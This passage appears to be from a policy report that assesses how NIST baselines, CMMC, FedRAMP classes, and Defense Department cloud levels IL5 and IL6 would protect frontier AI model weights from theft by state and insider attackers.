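NIST has said for more than a decade that its baselines do not address insiders or advanced persistent threats. Revision 4 of the catalogue, published in 2013, lists five situations "specifically not addressed in the baselines": insiders, advanced persistent threats, classified information, information that needs special protection under a law or policy, and systems that communicate across different security domains. The current document on baselines, from 2020, lists the same five in almost the same words.

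The last of these could also apply to weights. If a developer trains a model on an isolated network and then moves it to customer-facing servers, it has moved the weights from one security domain to another.

NIST did not choose the controls in the baselines to be sufficient against these threats, but the baselines are still of some use against insiders. Even the low baseline includes training on how to recognize them.

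NIST's catalogue already contains the extra controls. In NIST's announcement of the draft of Revision 4, Ron Ross, who led its FISMA work, said the agency had added controls against advanced persistent threats because many organizations were worried about them. Organizations could choose which of these controls to use. Some are still optional, including staff training on advanced persistent threats, a simple control that no baseline contains.

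NIST's own account shows that the high baseline is not equivalent to SL5. An OC5 operation is an extreme case of an advanced persistent threat, and NIST does not intend the baseline to be adequate against even much smaller threats of this kind.

### Federal requirements that name the advanced persistent threat

Two sets of federal requirements do name advanced persistent threats as the attacker: NIST's SP 800-172 and Level 3 of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the Defense Department's programme for checking its contractors. Both protect controlled unclassified information (CUI), meaning unclassified information that a law or policy requires people to safeguard.

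Both also build on SP 800-171, NIST's basic requirements for contractors that hold CUI. In the current version, Revision 3, NIST reorganized the requirements to match its main catalogue and added blanks for organizations to fill in, like those in the baselines.

SP 800-172 adds enhanced requirements for CUI connected with a critical programme or a high value asset, according to the law firm Wiley's *Contractors Should Prepare as NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements* (2026). The current edition, NIST's *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (2026), replaced one from February 2021. According to *NIST SP 800-172 Compliance Resource Center*, a guide by the vendor ComplianceForge, it has 115 requirements, which come from NIST's catalogue and go beyond the high baseline.

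That makes SP 800-172 a better starting point for protecting weights than the high baseline alone. But NIST does not expect agencies to select all of the requirements (Pillitteri and Ross, 2026). Each agency chooses the ones that suit its mission and risks, so a contractor could truthfully claim to meet its SP 800-172 obligations after implementing only a handful of them.

CMMC Level 3 is more uniform. Under the Defense Department's 2024 regulation, a contractor must meet the 110 requirements of the older Revision 2 of SP 800-171 and another 24 from the 2021 edition of SP 800-172. The 24 include:

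- a security operations centre that works around the clock
- a response team that can deploy within 24 hours
- regular searches for intruders who have evaded other defences
- penetration tests at least once a year
- physical or logical isolation of systems

The department's own assessors check compliance. In its article, Wiley treated the 2026 edition of SP 800-172 as something for contractors to prepare for, because the department had not yet adopted it into CMMC.

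The department planned to phase in CMMC, starting with contractor self-assessments in November 2025. Outside assessments for Level 2 were due to follow in November 2026, and Level 3 a year later, although the department could ask for Level 3 sooner in some contracts.

### Whether these requirements reach OC4

RAND placed both SP 800-171 and CMMC Level 3 at SL3, one level below what is needed to defend against an OC4 operation. The measures in CMMC Level 3 suggest that this placement is about right.

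Round-the-clock monitoring and searches for hidden intruders could disrupt an OC4 operation. Such an operation may last a year, which gives the defender many chances to notice it. An attacker who has to stay hidden for months also has to work more slowly and may give up on some approaches.

But most of these measures depend on someone detecting the attack, and an OC4 operation is likely to have enough zero-days to get past monitoring software. The isolation requirement would help more if contractors had to use physical separation, but they can use logical separation, which relies on software that may have its own flaws. CMMC Level 3 also omits SP 800-172's requirement that two people authorize critical operations, so a bribed administrator might still be able to act alone.

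A contractor that met every requirement in the 2026 edition of SP 800-172 would be better protected, perhaps enough to stop some OC4 operations. It would still need the SL4 measures designed specifically for weights, such as the hardware limit on output. Nobody has to meet the full set of requirements, so SP 800-172 does not guarantee this level of protection.

Scope is also a problem, because these rules apply only to CUI, and a commercial model's weights do not become CUI just because they are valuable or dangerous. A version that a developer trained for the Defense Department under contract might qualify, but the general model it started from probably would not, even though it could be just as useful to a thief. The department could write equivalent protection for the general model into a contract, but that would be a new requirement.

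### NIST's overlays for AI systems

NIST is also adapting its controls to AI through a series of overlays. The project began in 2025 as Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems. It became Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems on October 20, 2026, after an executive order required agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, lists five uses that the overlays will cover. Four are for organizations that use AI: adapting generative models, using predictive models, running a single agent, and running multiple agents. The fifth is for developers. The page includes model weights among the components that the overlays address.

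The most detailed text so far is an outline of the overlay for predictive AI, which NIST (2026) prepared for a workshop in January 2026. According to the outline, NIST builds each overlay by taking its published list of attacks on AI systems and matching each attack to controls that would counter it. It then identifies the controls that an organization should already have and adjusts the selection to the particular use. Like RAND, NIST starts with attacks and looks for defences. But NIST does not grade attackers by their resources, so a developer could not tell from an overlay whether it had done enough to stop an attack by a state.

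In the outline, NIST assumed that the AI system has a moderate impact level and already meets the moderate baseline. It said it would revisit this assumption after hearing from reviewers. A moderate rating is plausible for the outline's two examples, predicting when machines will need maintenance and screening job applications, but it would be too low for frontier weights.

The outline includes the control on preventing exfiltration, which is missing even from the high baseline. But NIST applied it mainly to information that leaks while people use a model, such as details of its training data. NIST also suggested that exfiltration may do less harm during development and training, and applied the control only to later stages. This would leave a dangerous gap for a frontier developer, because the weights are already valuable near the end of training, and a thief who took them then would have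 the model before its release.

NIST also proposed controls on partitioning systems, tracing components and using threat intelligence. Its list, which it described as incomplete, did not include two-person approval, covert channels or guards. The two physical controls on the list concern voltage and environmental alarms, which protect the machines from damage rather than the weights from theft.

The developer overlay should matter most for weights, but it comes third among the four planned overlay volumes. NIST intended to publish drafts of an introductory volume and the predictive AI overlay by June 2026, and to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. The project page, last updated in October 2026, lists no draft later than the January outline. For now, an agency that holds frontier weights has to choose the additional controls itself.

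### How well agencies meet FISMA

Agencies often fall short of what FISMA already requires. Each year an agency's inspector general, its internal watchdog, rates the agency's security programme on a five-level scale, and the top two levels normally count as effective. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported in January 2024 that no more than eight of 23 large civilian agencies earned an effective rating in any fiscal year from 2017 to 2022.

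These ratings describe whole agencies, so a small office with a skilled team could protect its weights much better than its parent agency's score suggests. It would still depend on that agency for any controls it inherited, which might include screening the people who could steal a copy.

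## FedRAMP High, now Class D

An agency that rents cloud computing still has to authorize its own system under FISMA, but the cloud company operates many of the safeguards. Without a shared process, the company would have to prove its defences separately to each agency that wanted to buy from it. FedRAMP, which the General Services Administration (GSA) runs, collects the evidence once so that all agencies can reuse it.

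The programme dates from 2011. Congress wrote it into law in December 2022, according to Elevate Consult's *FedRAMP Controls*, and created the FedRAMP Board, a group of up to seven senior officials who advise GSA on the requirements. RAND placed FedRAMP High at SL4, above the other unclassified standards it used.

### Certification and authorization

Each agency still decides for itself whether to authorize a service that has a FedRAMP certificate. For example, two agencies might want the same certified email service, one to send press releases and the other to write to witnesses in criminal cases. Both would get the same evidence, but the second could reasonably ask for more protection or refuse the service.

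Many people misunderstood FedRAMP's certificates while it called them "authorizations". When it proposed new names, FedRAMP said cloud companies frequently mistook an authorization for permission to sell to the whole government. Some agency officials had adopted services without reading the evidence.

FedRAMP now uses four classes:

| Class | Former name | What FedRAMP considers it adequate for |
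|---|---|---|
| A | None | Pilots, testing and very low-risk uses |
| B | Low | Most low-impact systems |
| C | Moderate | Most low- and moderate-impact systems |
| D | High | Most systems at any impact level |

Agencies can also use a service for a more sensitive system than its class suggests if they add their own safeguards. No class covers classified systems, and the Defense Department has further requirements for clouds at IL5 and IL6.

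Certificates also come in two types. Rev5, the older type, is named after the fifth revision of NIST's catalogue and relies mainly on documented plans. The newer type, 20x, relies mainly on measured results, such as automated checks of how a system is configured.

As of December 2026, a company can get a Class D certificate only under Rev5, and only with a sponsoring agency that has already authorized the service for its own use. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) announced temporary Rev5 routes for some companies without a sponsor, but only for Classes B and C. An AI developer therefore can't get a Class D certificate for its own service until it finds a willing federal customer.

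### What Class D adds to NIST's high baseline

FedRAMP (2026) lists 409 controls for a Rev5 Class D certificate. The list includes 369 of the 370 controls in NIST's high baseline, omitting only the plan of action and milestones, and adds 40 others from NIST's catalogue. FedRAMP's older High baseline included that control, for a total of 410.

Several of the 40 additions would help against the theft of weights:

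- preventing exfiltration, and testing whether the defences against it work
- analysing outgoing traffic for hidden leaks
- red-team exercises
- procedures for incidents that involve insiders
- refusing to install software without a valid digital signature

FedRAMP also requires red-team exercises at Class C. The exfiltration control is the more valuable addition for protecting weights, but it doesn't limit how much data an approved connection can carry.

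Class D still omits most of the stronger controls missing from the high baseline, including two-person approval, one-way network links, continuous guards and limits on covert channels.

### Who checks the controls

A cloud company hires an independent assessor recognized by FedRAMP. For Classes B to D, the assessment must be less than three months old when the company applies. If it is three to nine months old, an assessor can review what has changed instead of starting again. FedRAMP then carries out the final assessment, and the company needs a new independent assessment every year.

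This process works only if the company can explain its own system. *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit"* (Dudley and Burke, 2026) describes how FedRAMP approved one of Microsoft's biggest cloud services without a full explanation of its security. In 2024, federal reviewers criticized the service's "lack of proper detailed security documentation." Microsoft had not fully explained how it protected sensitive data moving between servers, so the reviewers couldn't vouch for the service's security. Agencies could therefore learn little from the approval about the parts the reviewers couldn't assess, though this doesn't show that the service was insecure.

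Monitoring continues after certification, and in practice it used to consist largely of monthly scans for known vulnerabilities. The 2026 rules require much more, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). Companies now report every quarter on incidents, major changes and the vulnerabilities they have decided to accept. A company must also give 30 business days' notice before a change that could bring substantial new risks.

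Companies used to have one hour to report any incident. A Class D company now has 15 minutes to make its first report of a serious incident, while a Class A or B company has up to one business day for a minor one. Fast reporting helps agencies protect their own data, but it can't undo the theft of model weights.

### Which of the 2026 changes affect protection

The Consolidated Rules for 2026 took effect on July 4, 2026, and FedRAMP begins to enforce them on January 1, 2027. Companies that already hold Rev5 certificates must generally adopt the rules at their first independent assessment after that date. Because assessments are annual, some Class D services may follow parts of the old rules until late 2027.

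FedRAMP will stop accepting applications for new Rev5 certificates on June 11, 2027. Existing certificates remain valid until at least December 31, 2028, unless FedRAMP receives other instructions.

Many of the changes are to paperwork. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* lists new names for documents and a move from Word and Excel templates to machine-readable files. These changes don't directly strengthen or weaken any safeguard, but the new files could help an agency notice sooner when a safeguard stops working.

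The change most likely to affect protection is that FedRAMP has removed most of the values it set for the blanks in NIST's controls. It used to fill in most of these blanks for cloud companies, so every High service had to meet the same minimum. Each company now chooses its own values.

FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome of Rev5 Baseline RFCs (RFC-0026 through RFC-0030)* (2026) explains the reasoning. When FedRAMP required something every 30 days, companies aimed for every 30 days, even if their commercial service already did it daily. FedRAMP expects companies to describe what they actually do and to compete on quality, which should lead to better security.

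That may be true of companies that already exceed the old minimum. But the change also lets a company choose a weaker value. One Class D company could review its administrators' accounts every week and another every six months, and both could hold the same certificate if FedRAMP accepted their reasons. Agencies that read the evidence can find the difference.

FedRAMP also no longer assumes that all federal customer data is sensitive, and it now expects encryption that meets NIST's FIPS 140 standard only for sensitive data. This change makes less difference at Class D than at the lower classes, because FedRAMP's *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026) still requires Class D companies to use validated modules whenever they encrypt federal customer data, while Class C companies only "should" do so.

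A Class D company may also use updated versions of a validated module. This probably improves protection, because the company can install a security fix without waiting for a laboratory to validate the new version.

The new vulnerability rules could also improve protection. Companies must look for all potential vulnerabilities, whereas many previously relied on monthly scans. FedRAMP dropped the plans of action and milestones because companies mostly used them to tolerate vulnerabilities for long periods. Companies must now list the vulnerabilities they accept, which is more candid, but attackers can still exploit them.

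### Whether Class D implies a minimum of protection

FedRAMP warns that a class shows "the level of assurance provided, not the level of security or protection provided." Taken literally, this would rule out equating a class with one of RAND's levels, which describe security. The distinction is easy to miss, and an otherwise careful summary of the rules by Davis Wright Tremaine described the classes as representing the level of security a cloud service provides.

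A Class D certificate is some evidence of protection, although FedRAMP is right that nobody should rank two services by their class. Under Rev5, the company has to account for all 409 controls, and an outside assessor checks its work. A company that never tested its defences or monitored its outgoing traffic would have trouble getting the certificate.

A Rev5 Class D certificate is therefore evidence that a service meets some minimum, but a lower class isn't evidence that a service falls below it.

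That minimum covers many subjects but may not be very demanding on any of them. According to FedRAMP's *Choosing a Certification Class*, companies may tailor the controls to weight security objectives differently. For example, a company could concentrate on keeping its service running and do less to keep data secret. Companies now also choose most of the values, so the strength of a particular safeguard depends largely on the company.

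RAND's use of FedRAMP High is consistent with FedRAMP's warning because RAND asked for the controls, not the certificate. But RAND wrote in 2024, when FedRAMP still set most of the controls' values. A developer that wants to follow RAND's recommendation as written should probably use the 2024 baseline with those values, because a Class D certificate from 2027 could be based on weaker ones.

Even the 2024 baseline is only one of the 42 items for SL4, and an assessor could confirm that every baseline control is in place without considering whether an OC4 operation would succeed.

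### The 20x Class D pilot

FedRAMP's *RFC-0033 20x Phase 4 Development Tracks for 20x Class D*, a request for comment from September 2026, describes plans to replace Rev5 Class D with a 20x version. The new class is for systems where a security failure could cause catastrophic harm, including loss of life. FedRAMP expects it to provide more assurance than Rev5 Class D but doubts that many commercial services will pay for the added assurance.

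FedRAMP 20x replaces a list of controls with Key Security Indicators, which describe results that a company should achieve, such as restricting network traffic. Under the current rules, a Class D company needs at least four automated ways of checking each indicator, compared with two at Class C. It also has to supply 18 months of past results instead of six. These requirements give an agency more reliable evidence about a company's safeguards, but they don't in themselves make those safeguards stronger.

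RFC-0033 proposed a pilot with at most ten participants. FedRAMP hoped at least three agencies would use evidence from the pilot to authorize a service while the pilot was running. After the pilot, a service would have to spend six months at Class C without needing corrective action before moving up to Class D. The proposal also included new indicators on foreign ownership, control or influence. These could matter for weights, because a state with influence over a cloud company might not need to hack it to obtain them.

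FedRAMP (2026) published the full proposed requirements as RFC-0036 on October 15. Lazarus Alliance's *FedRAMP 20x Phase 4 Is Open* (2026), a guide by a security vendor, describes several of them. Some are looser than the September proposal:

| Subject | RFC-0033, September | RFC-0036, October |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud that the service runs on | Must be Class D | May be Class C or D |
| Services from other companies | Must be certified at Class B or above | Should be certified if they are likely to handle federal data |
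| Foreign ownership | New indicators | Company tracks it; each agency decides what is acceptable |

A company under substantial foreign influence could apparently still earn the certificate, and one agency might accept a risk that another refused.

FedRAMP had planned to publish the final pilot requirements on November 18, but on November 16 it delayed the pilot until January 2027 and promised new details by mid-December. The October requirements are therefore still proposals. For some of the evidence, FedRAMP's *Security Decision Record* (2026) currently says only that Class D companies must "significantly supersede" what the lower classes provide, and leaves the specifics to the pilot.

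Few companies were ready in any case. To join the pilot on its original schedule, a company needed a full 20x Class C certificate before December 1. The AI company Perplexity received the first such certificate in early November (Will, 2026, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*).

Because of the delay, this phase of 20x will last until at least June 2027, the same month FedRAMP stops accepting new Rev5 applications. A company outside the pilot might then have no way to apply for Class D until FedRAMP finishes the new rules.

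### AI developers that run their own data centres

So far, 20x has covered only services that run on infrastructure with a Rev5 certificate. A lab that ran its own data centre would have to apply under Rev5 while FedRAMP still accepts Rev5 applications. RFC-0033 calls a service run from such a data centre self-hosted, and it also uses the term for services run from rented space if the lab is responsible for the equipment.

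FedRAMP intends to admit self-hosted services to 20x through its rules for 2027. It wants to rely as far as possible on certificates that data centres already hold from industry schemes, which would save companies a lot of duplicated work. How well this protected model weights would depend largely on which schemes FedRAMP chose, because a certificate meant for ordinary commercial customers might not cover armed break-ins or bugged equipment.

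A new AI developer would probably have little influence on these rules. FedRAMP planned to consult companies that already hold a Rev5 Class C or D certificate and have at least 15 recorded uses by agencies. Others could submit public comments.

A certificate applies to a particular service, so a lab could also certify much less than its whole operation. Suppose a lab gets Class D for a chatbot it sells to agencies. The cluster where it trains the underlying model may have no part in running the chatbot, so it could stay outside the assessment. The same weights would exist in both places, and a thief would try the less protected one.

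A government laboratory that hosted models for other agencies would come under different rules. Comply Defense's *FedRAMP Class G* describes a planned class for services that agencies run themselves. That class relies on the agency's own authorization, so the protection's strength would again depend on the controls the agency chose.

### A lab's weights in a Class D region

Suppose a private lab rents space in a cloud region with a Rev5 Class D certificate, stores a 1 TB weight file there and serves its customers from that region. The certificate belongs to the cloud company and covers that company's buildings, staff and systems, but not the accounts the lab sets up, the people it hires or the software it writes.

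These are the main SL4 measures, with what the lab could conclude from the certificate:

| RAND's SL4 measure | Does the certificate establish it? |
|---|---|
| Controls commensurate with FedRAMP High | Largely, for the cloud company's part only |
| Testing defences by attacking them | Partly: the cloud company's defences, not the lab's |
| Strict screening and monitoring of people with access to weights | No: ordinary screening, and only of the cloud company's staff |
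| Weights on physically isolated machines | No |
| Simple, specialized hardware on every outside connection | No |
| Physical limit on total output | No |
| Confidential computing | No, though the cloud company may offer it |
| Four independent security layers | No |
| About 100 security staff, ten with experience of state attackers | No |

The certificate would establish most of one item and part of another. The lab could supply some of the rest itself, for example by hiring more security staff. It would need the cloud company's help to add a physical limit on output, because that company controls the cables and network equipment.

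The division of responsibility also leaves room for a simple theft. If the lab gave an engineer permission to download the weights, the engineer could copy them to another account and from there to anywhere else. The cloud company's controls might all work as intended and still not stop the theft, because the company would see an authorized customer moving its own data.

Several of the Class D rules also leave out the lab's weights, because they protect "federal customer data", which FedRAMP (2026) limits to data that agencies own. If a thief took the weights and left agency data alone, the cloud company would have no duty under FedRAMP to report the theft within 15 minutes. The requirement for FIPS 140 encryption wouldn't apply to the weights either, although the company may well use the same encryption for everyone in the region. The lab would have to write both duties into its contract.

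The position is less clear if a government office borrows the weights for testing and uploads them to the cloud itself. FedRAMP's definition includes anything that an agency uploads, but its explanatory note limits the term to data that agencies own. A borrowed copy fits the definition but not the note, so here too the contract should settle whether the term covers it.

The lab may also miss out on the assurance that distinguishes Class D from the lower classes. Class C and D companies give agencies detailed information about how they run their services, which FedRAMP says they would typically never share with private customers. Because the lab is a private customer, it would benefit from the controls but couldn't find out how strong they are unless the cloud company agreed to share the evidence.

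## How classified networks and clouds are authorized

No FedRAMP class or equivalent certificate covers classified data. Several government bodies authorize classified systems, each for its own part of the government. Most start from the same baselines, but each adds its own rules and decides for itself which risks to accept.

### Who authorizes what

| System | Who authorizes it |
|---|---|
| An agency's own classified system | An official of that agency |
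| A defence contractor's classified system | The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) |
| A commercial cloud that holds Defense Department data up to Secret | The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), then an official of the customer |
| A TS/SCI system | The responsible intelligence agency |

The shared baselines come from CNSSI 1253, the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS) instruction for choosing controls. It applies to all national security systems, including some unclassified ones, such as those critical to a military mission. CNSS describes its requirements as minimum standards that a department may exceed, and it left the powers of the Director of National Intelligence unchanged.

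Agencies have built their own processes around CNSSI 1253. The Department of Homeland Security's *National Security Systems Control Guidance* applies to the department's national security systems from unclassified to Top Secret. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission includes CNSSI 1253 and an overlay for classified systems in its *Authorizing Official Program Guidance Documents*. DCSA (2020) also draws on CNSSI 1253 in its separate process for contractors that hold classified information.

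Like FISMA, these processes do not apply to a developer that keeps its weights on its own network and does no government work there.

### How CNSSI 1253 differs from the ordinary baselines

The government office that tests frontier models on borrowed weights had to start from NIST's high baseline because one of its system's three ratings was high. If it were running a national security system, it would keep the ratings separate and start with the high controls for confidentiality, the moderate ones for integrity and the low ones for availability. CNSS chose this method because it matches controls to a system more closely and requires less tailoring afterwards.

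The national security baselines are also larger than NIST's, but the difference depends on a system's rating. In the first eleven groups of access controls, CNSS added 18 controls for systems rated low for confidentiality but only four for systems rated high, because NIST's high baseline already included most of the others. The four cover privileged accounts, shared accounts, file sharing between users, and the privileges software runs with. A system that holds frontier weights would rate high, so it would gain little in this area from becoming a national security system.

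CNSS also set many of the values that NIST leaves to agencies, and an agency may replace them only with values at least as strict. For example, agencies must review user accounts at least every quarter and disable an account within 30 minutes of discovering that its user poses a significant risk. In 30 minutes, a thief with a connection of one gigabit per second could send out 225 GB, almost all of a 4-bit copy of a 1 TB model.

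The CNSS baselines also omit some of the stronger controls in NIST's catalogue. CNSS did not select the general control on two-person approval or the one on one-way network links for systems at any rating.

Overlays cover some of what the baselines leave out. CNSS publishes them for, among other things, classified systems, intelligence information and cross-domain connections, which link one security domain to another. An agency answers a set of questions to find out which overlays apply. If two conflict, the authorizing official settles it with the people responsible for the system and its data.

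### What the rules assume about attackers

CNSS added two assumptions about attackers to NIST's. It assumes that national security organizations have insider threats, and that advanced persistent threats are targeting national security systems and "may already exist within" them. Both assumptions were already in the previous edition, CNSS's *Security Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2014).

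These assumptions bring the CNSS baselines much closer to RAND's approach than NIST's baselines are. In its tables, CNSS marks many of the added controls as protection against insiders or advanced persistent threats, but it said that it intended the baselines to provide only minimum protection against these threats. CNSS also did not grade attackers by their resources, so an agency can't tell from the baselines whether its system should withstand an OC4 or an OC5 operation.

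The DoD CIO's *Cloud Security Playbook Overview* (2024) quotes the Secretary of Homeland Security's warning that state attackers were getting better at compromising cloud services. The Defense Department's main response is a set of requirements that become stricter as the data becomes more sensitive.

### What IL5 adds to FedRAMP High

DISA sets these requirements in its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025), which defines four levels: IL2, IL4, IL5 and IL6. That version dates from January 2025. Knox Systems' *DoD Cloud Computing SRG* (2026), a vendor's guide, lists release 6 from December 2025 as the current version. Knox describes the same four levels, but some details may have changed since the January version.

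| | IL5 | IL6 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Sensitive unclassified data, including national security data | Data classified up to Secret |
| Starting point | FedRAMP High | FedRAMP High, national security controls and the classified overlay |
| Customers on the same hardware | Federal agencies and contractors working for them | The same, for Secret work only |
| Network | The department's unclassified network, and often the internet | The department's Secret network or other approved circuits |
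| Cloud company's staff | US citizens, nationals or other "US persons" | Cleared US citizens |

An ordinary IL5 service has few extra controls to meet. According to the assessment firm Schellman's *What are the 2024 DoD Cloud Computing Security Requirements (SRG)* (2024), IL5 added ten controls to the 410 in FedRAMP's High baseline at the time, and IL6 added 13. One more applied to services that used cross-domain devices. The ten IL5 controls include keeping data under US jurisdiction, giving the customer control of encryption keys, and restricting code from elsewhere, such as scripts in documents.

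The list is much longer for a national security system. Schellman estimated that the department may impose about 178 more controls and parameter values on such a system at IL5. Some of those would only set a stricter value for a control the company already had.

More importantly, IL5 adds a requirement that the cloud company keep government data on different hardware from private customers' data. This protects against a thief who rents space on the same machine and breaks out of it through a flaw in the cloud software. Yet elsewhere in the same guide, DISA said logical separation was enough for the unclassified levels, which include IL5. DISA was reviewing the IL5 rules in January 2025, so a developer should check the current edition before relying on physical separation.

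IL5 does not require isolation from the internet. The department's users normally reach an outside cloud through a cloud access point, a set of firewalls and monitoring tools. The access point allows replies to the users' requests but blocks most traffic that originates in the cloud. It is meant mainly to protect the department's network from the cloud service, and DISA stated that it does not protect the application in the cloud.

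A thief who broke into an IL5 service that was also connected to the internet could try to send the weights out over that connection, bypassing the access point. The cloud company must defend its own internet connection, but the strength of that defence varies by service.

FedRAMP's 2026 changes could also weaken IL5 slightly. According to Schellman's list, the department let cloud companies use FedRAMP's values for some controls. FedRAMP High required companies to cut off a departing employee's access within one hour, while the department's value allowed up to five working days if the employee left voluntarily. FedRAMP has since removed most of its values. If this was one of them, a company could use the department's looser limit unless DISA has tightened it.

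### What IL6 adds for Secret data

IL6 changes the network as well as the list of controls. The cloud company builds a separate service in a facility approved for classified work, on hardware that serves only federal customers. Staff must manage the service from within the Secret environment rather than from the company's corporate network.

This protects weights much better because an attacker on the internet has no direct route to the service. The attacker would need an insider, tampered equipment, a flaw in a device that connects the Secret network to another one, or a foothold on the Secret network itself. An OC3 group that relies on remote hacking would probably have great difficulty with any of these, but a leading state could try all of them.

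Even so, an IL6 service is not isolated the way RAND recommends for training at SL5. It connects to SIPRNet, the department's Secret network, which also serves other agencies and contractors. Federal customers can share hardware, with only software separating them. An attacker who took over one customer's system and knew of a flaw in that software might be able to reach another customer's weights.

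An attacker may also know the software, because DISA expects an IL6 service to be "an exact or close copy" of the company's commercial one. This gives the government a mature product that many customers have tested. But a hostile state could rent the commercial version, search it for flaws, and save any it found for an attack on the classified copy.

Schellman reported that the department's 2024 rules now let it look for such flaws by running its own penetration tests on IL6 services, in addition to those the cloud company arranges. The department doesn't have to run these tests, so some services might never receive one.

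A private lab can't simply apply for IL6 authorization to protect its weights. The cloud company needs clearance for the building that houses the service, and it can get this only under a government contract that involves classified work. DISA said a company cannot get IL6 authorization until it has such a contract. A lab could copy the IL6 safeguards on its own premises, but it would not have official approval.

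### Top Secret systems and reciprocity

DISA's cloud scale stops at Secret. For more highly classified work, its *Department of Defense Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide* (2016) referred readers to the policies of the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and said the intelligence agencies offered approved clouds at those levels.

Intelligence agencies authorize their systems under Intelligence Community Directive 503, which the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2008. As under FISMA, an official in each agency decides which risks to accept. The controls come mainly from CNSSI 1253 and its overlays, but each agency tailors them, so two Top Secret systems may have different safeguards.

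The directive also calls for reciprocity, which means that one agency accepts another's assessment instead of repeating it. For example, if one intelligence agency has tested a system for running AI models, a second agency that wants to use the same system can rely on those test results and examine only what is different about its own setup. This saves time and money, but a flaw the first agency missed could end up in both agencies' systems.

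Under reciprocity, agencies reuse each other's evidence more readily than they accept each other's authorization decisions. At IL2, its lowest cloud level, the Defense Department accepts FedRAMP Moderate and High certificates without further assessment of controls. At IL5 and IL6, it reuses FedRAMP's evidence but assesses its own requirements separately. DISA warned that another agency "may have accepted risks that are not appropriate for DOD to accept". The department applies the same caution internally. If an Army official authorizes a cloud service, for example, the authorization covers only the Army's use. DISA has to sign the authorization before it can cover the whole department.

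### How data crosses between networks

Data still has to move into and out of a Secret or Top Secret network. For example, a laboratory might have to bring in a new model from an unclassified network and later send out a report about it. The laboratory can carry the data on discs or use a cross-domain device, which sits between two networks and passes only the data that its rules allow.

The simplest kind carries data in only one direction. It might have a light source at one end of an optical fibre and only a sensor at the other, so the receiving network has no physical way to transmit over the link. Such a link could bring a 1 TB weight file onto a Secret network without creating a way to send it back.

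Sending data out is harder to make safe. The device has to check that each message contains only what its rules permit. NIST's catalogue has controls for many of the steps:

- identifying the type of data and checking that its format is valid
- removing hidden or forbidden content
- passing the data through several filters in sequence, so that none can be skipped
- having a person review it

CNSS included none of these filtering controls in its baselines, because systems with cross-domain connections get a separate overlay. At the department's cloud levels, one additional control requires a mechanism to enforce the rules between the two networks. NIST lets an agency choose physical or logical enforcement for that control, and Schellman listed no choice by the department.

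Filters are better at stopping secret documents than at stopping weights, because they can search a document for classification markings or forbidden words. A thief could encode weights as ordinary-looking numbers in a test report, and a filter that checked only the format would let them through.

A limit on volume would help much more. If a laboratory's device released at most 10 MB of test results a day, a thief who filled the whole allowance with weights would need 27 years to take 100 GB, the cautious estimate for a 1 TB model. At 10 GB a day, the theft would take ten days.

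### Which rules stop an attack

Some of the rules for a Secret cloud make theft harder, and others determine who has to approve the service:

| IL6 rule | Effect |
|---|---|
| No direct route from the internet | Makes theft harder |
| No private customers on the same hardware | Makes theft harder |
| Cleared staff | Makes theft harder, mainly by insiders |
| Independent assessment every year | Provides evidence about the safeguards |
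| DISA's provisional authorization | Approves the cloud service in general |
| Customer's authorization to operate | Approves one particular use and accepts its risk |
| Six months' notice if the cloud company may change owners | Gives officials time to reconsider |

The last three rules can improve security indirectly, because an official can refuse a weak service or insist on changes, but the approvals themselves do not block an attacker. DISA defined its provisional authorization as "an acknowledgement of risk".

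In September 2025 the Defense Department announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, a successor to the Risk Management Framework it has used for authorization decisions. The new process has five phases, from design to operations, and relies more on automation and continuous monitoring and less on periodic paperwork. These changes could help officials notice sooner when a safeguard fails. The new process may take time to reach cloud services, since Knox Systems still described their authorization in terms of the older framework in August 2026.

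### How an official can approve a system with known weaknesses

Suppose the testing office keeps a Secret copy of a model's weights on an IL6 service. Twelve people have accounts there, but only three may read the weights. Assessors find a flaw in the storage software that would let any of the twelve read every file. Fixing it would require shutting the system down for two weeks, and the office has only a month left to test the model before its release.

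The authorizing official could refuse to let the system run until the office fixes the flaw. She could also reasonably approve it for 60 days, because all twelve people have clearances, the service has no internet connection, and the office has promised to review the access logs daily. She records the flaw and the deadline for fixing it in the plan of action and milestones, and the tests go ahead.

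Suppose each account has a 1% chance of falling under a foreign state's control during those 60 days, independently of the others. With the flaw fixed, the state would need one of three accounts, and its chance of getting at least one would be about 3%. With the flaw in place, any of the twelve would be enough, and the chance would be about 11%. The official may decide that the tests are worth the extra risk. Her decision would follow the rules, but the system would be easier to steal from than you would expect from its list of controls.

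CNSS doesn't let an agency remove a control from its list for lack of money or staff. The agency must record the control as missing, explain why, and describe the risk. The 2014 edition let the official choose whether to include this in the plan of action, but the 2022 edition made it compulsory. This gives officials a more accurate picture of their systems, though they can still approve a system with controls missing.

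DISA described several cases in which the department tolerates a known shortfall across many cloud services:

- Department policy requires administrators of its systems to log in with a government-approved hardware token. At IL5, the department was not enforcing this for cloud companies' own administrators, who could use a somewhat weaker kind of token.
- If a customer can't encrypt its stored data with keys that it controls, its authorizing official may accept the risk after an analysis.
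- When DISA tightened its requirements, existing IL5 and IL6 services had until the end of 2025 to adopt the current version of NIST's controls. In the meantime, each customer's official had to decide whether to accept risks that nobody had yet assessed.

Each of these compromises may be sensible, because a department could do little work if it shut down every service whenever it changed a rule. But a state planning an attack could exploit the same gaps, and a developer can't assume that an authorized service meets every requirement on the day its weights arrive.

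### What is not public

CNSS's baselines and DISA's guide for cloud companies are public, but details about particular services are harder to get. If a cloud service is only for the Defense Department, DISA releases its assessment documents only through the department's own catalogue. Schellman found the full list of controls for each level in a separate spreadsheet, not in the 2024 guide itself.

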